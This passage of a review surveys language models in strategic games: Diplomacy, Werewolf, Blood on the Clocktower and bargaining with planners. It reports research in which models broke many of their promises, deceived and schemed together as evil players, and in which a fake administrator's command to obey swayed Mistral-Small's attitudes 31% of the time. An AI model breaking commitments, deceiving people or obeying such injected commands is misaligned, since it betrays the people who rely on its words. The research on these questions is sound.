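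*Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2020) studies a stricter requirement, that each player's strategy be a best response for every set of payoffs in the range. No pair of strategies meets this requirement in the example above, because the opponent's equilibrium mixture also changes with the unknown payoff.

Robust methods work only if the true payoff lies within the stated range. A language model that is confidently wrong about what the other side wants will give a range that is too narrow, and the solver can't detect the error. A very wide range is safer, but the resulting strategy may be too cautious to win anything.

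### Diplomacy without a planner

Recent language models can play full Diplomacy, including the negotiation, without a planner or special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave each model a written description of the board, a list of its legal moves and the nearest enemy units, and had it keep a private diary. Each model played France in 20 games, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders. Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, played the six other countries.

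The score combines how long a player survives, how many supply centres it ends with and how early it wins. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6, while the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 29.4. The margins of error for the leaders were three to four points, so the order at the top is uncertain. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones.

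Part of the models' weakness was excessive caution, which prompting could reduce without a planner. Mistral-Small at first ordered its units to hold in 58.9% of cases. This fell to 45.8% when the prompt lightly encouraged attacks, and to 24.1% when the prompt stated that holding never wins. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one. According to an article in Every about the same project, such prompting also made GPT-5 a strong player. Comparing a hybrid with a poorly prompted model would therefore exaggerate the planner's value.

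The models often failed to do what they had promised. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify promises in eight games for each of four models and check them against the orders that followed. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. For promises to support another player's unit, it was between 66% and 76%. Some of these failures may reflect incompetence, since the count includes failures to act, and the models struggled to write valid support orders. Cicero's much lower rate of broken commitments isn't comparable because Wongkamjan and colleagues measured it per message, using a different program. Still, a model that drafts its messages and orders separately has no mechanism like Cicero's intents to keep them consistent.

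Negotiation may also have hurt the best model's performance. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from players it had befriended.

Another experiment tested how easily words alone could sway a model. Turkey had one round of messages to improve its relations with the other countries, which were all against it and were played by Mistral-Small. Lies worked 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command to obey worked 31% of the time and caused much larger shifts in attitude. The experiment measured only Mistral-Small's reported attitudes, so it isn't clear how many moves would have changed. A planner that calculates what each move is worth, as Cicero's did, offers some protection against such manipulation.

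None of these games included people or Cicero, the opponents were weak, and in the main comparison the tested model always played France. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the messages of people and language models, but it focuses on negotiation tactics and how they relate to success. Nobody seems to have given a recent model a planner in full Diplomacy and measured how much the model improved. The nearest comparison is DipLLM, which scored higher with search added, but its games had no messages.

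### Werewolf and other games with hidden teams

The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't cover Werewolf, even though one team wins and the other loses. It would apply if the members of each team shared everything they knew, because each team could then act as a single player. Bakhtin and colleagues make this point about the video game Dota 2, where teammates do share their information. Villagers in Werewolf have private information but don't know who their teammates are, so they can't safely pool it, and their main task is to work out whom to trust.

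Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. The models play entirely in natural language, and each must sometimes deceive and sometimes detect deception. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking at launch. They could detect when a player's votes contradicted their public claims, and used this to persuade teammates.

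Game Arena ranks the models by an "Equilibrium Rating" based on games between them, so the ranking doesn't show how well they would do against people or an agent with a solver. Xu and colleagues' Werewolf agent, which learned from CFR, did better than agents that relied on prompting, but it was built on a small Llama model. No published match seems to test whether a solver would help a frontier model at Werewolf.

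Later models can coordinate lies with their teammates. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. The evil players know each other, and each night their leader, the Demon, kills someone. The good players win by executing the Demon. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes evil players who schemed together in secret and improvised bluffs, and good players who exposed them by combining their information. He also found the models limited in strategy over longer stretches of a game. A planner should help most with this longer-term strategy, but it would need to simulate how all the other players would respond to a lie.

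### Bargaining with and without a planner

Bargaining is the only mixed-motive setting here with direct comparisons. Gemp and colleagues found that a language model did better in simulated fruit trades when a solver chose its instructions than when it had none. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of using extra computation, including their own, in which the model simulates the rest of the conversation before it sends a message. The table covers price negotiations against an opponent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It shows how many points each method added to the average reward, on the study's scale, compared with the same model answering directly.

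| Model and role | Longer reasoning | Model rates several candidates | Simulates the opponent's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | not available | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | not available | +10.6 | +14.7 |

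The margins of error are between one and three points. When Claude and Qwen3 were sellers, writing several candidate messages and picking the one a model rated highest was enough to get most of the improvement. Simulation mattered more for buyers, where rating the candidates alone helped much less. Longer reasoning helped Qwen3 a great deal as a seller but not at all as a buyer.

The simulations also helped the agents learn from experience. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times without simulation, the results of the last five negotiations were mostly similar to those of the first five, even though the models could read the whole history. With simulation, predictions about the opponent became more accurate as the history grew.

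In a second game, two agents trade resources that they value differently, so a good trade benefits both. The combined value to both agents was highest when both used simulation, so better planning increased the total gain rather than just shifting it between them. This is encouraging for hybrids in mixed-motive games, although both agents were language models and the method has no protection against an opponent who anticipates it.

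Such protection may be worth little in this setting anyway. Liu and colleagues proved that for any fixed policy there is an opponent against whom it earns only a tiny fraction of the possible payoff, at most one divided by the number of messages the player could send. One example is an opponent who makes a deal only after hearing one particular sentence. Safety against every conceivable opponent is therefore the wrong aim in free-form negotiation, and predicting the actual opponent matters more.

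*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language models could infer what the other side wanted but didn't use this to reach better bargains. If that also holds for the newest models, it favours a hybrid in which the language model estimates the other side's preferences and a planner works out what to offer.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) indicates how much such a planner could gain. It had pairs of language models bargain over supply contracts without knowing each other's private information, and compared their bargaining with an equilibrium calculated for rational players.

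| | Language models | Equilibrium players |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible gains realised | 95.4% | 100% |
| The same, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models nearly always reached a good deal, but they took more than twice as long as they would have in equilibrium and lost almost a third of the deal's value to the delay. A negotiator could use a solver to decide when to stop haggling, but the study didn't pair one with a language model. The equilibrium figures also apply only when both sides follow the equilibrium strategy. If the other side keeps asking for more, even a negotiator who makes the right offer in the first round has to wait.
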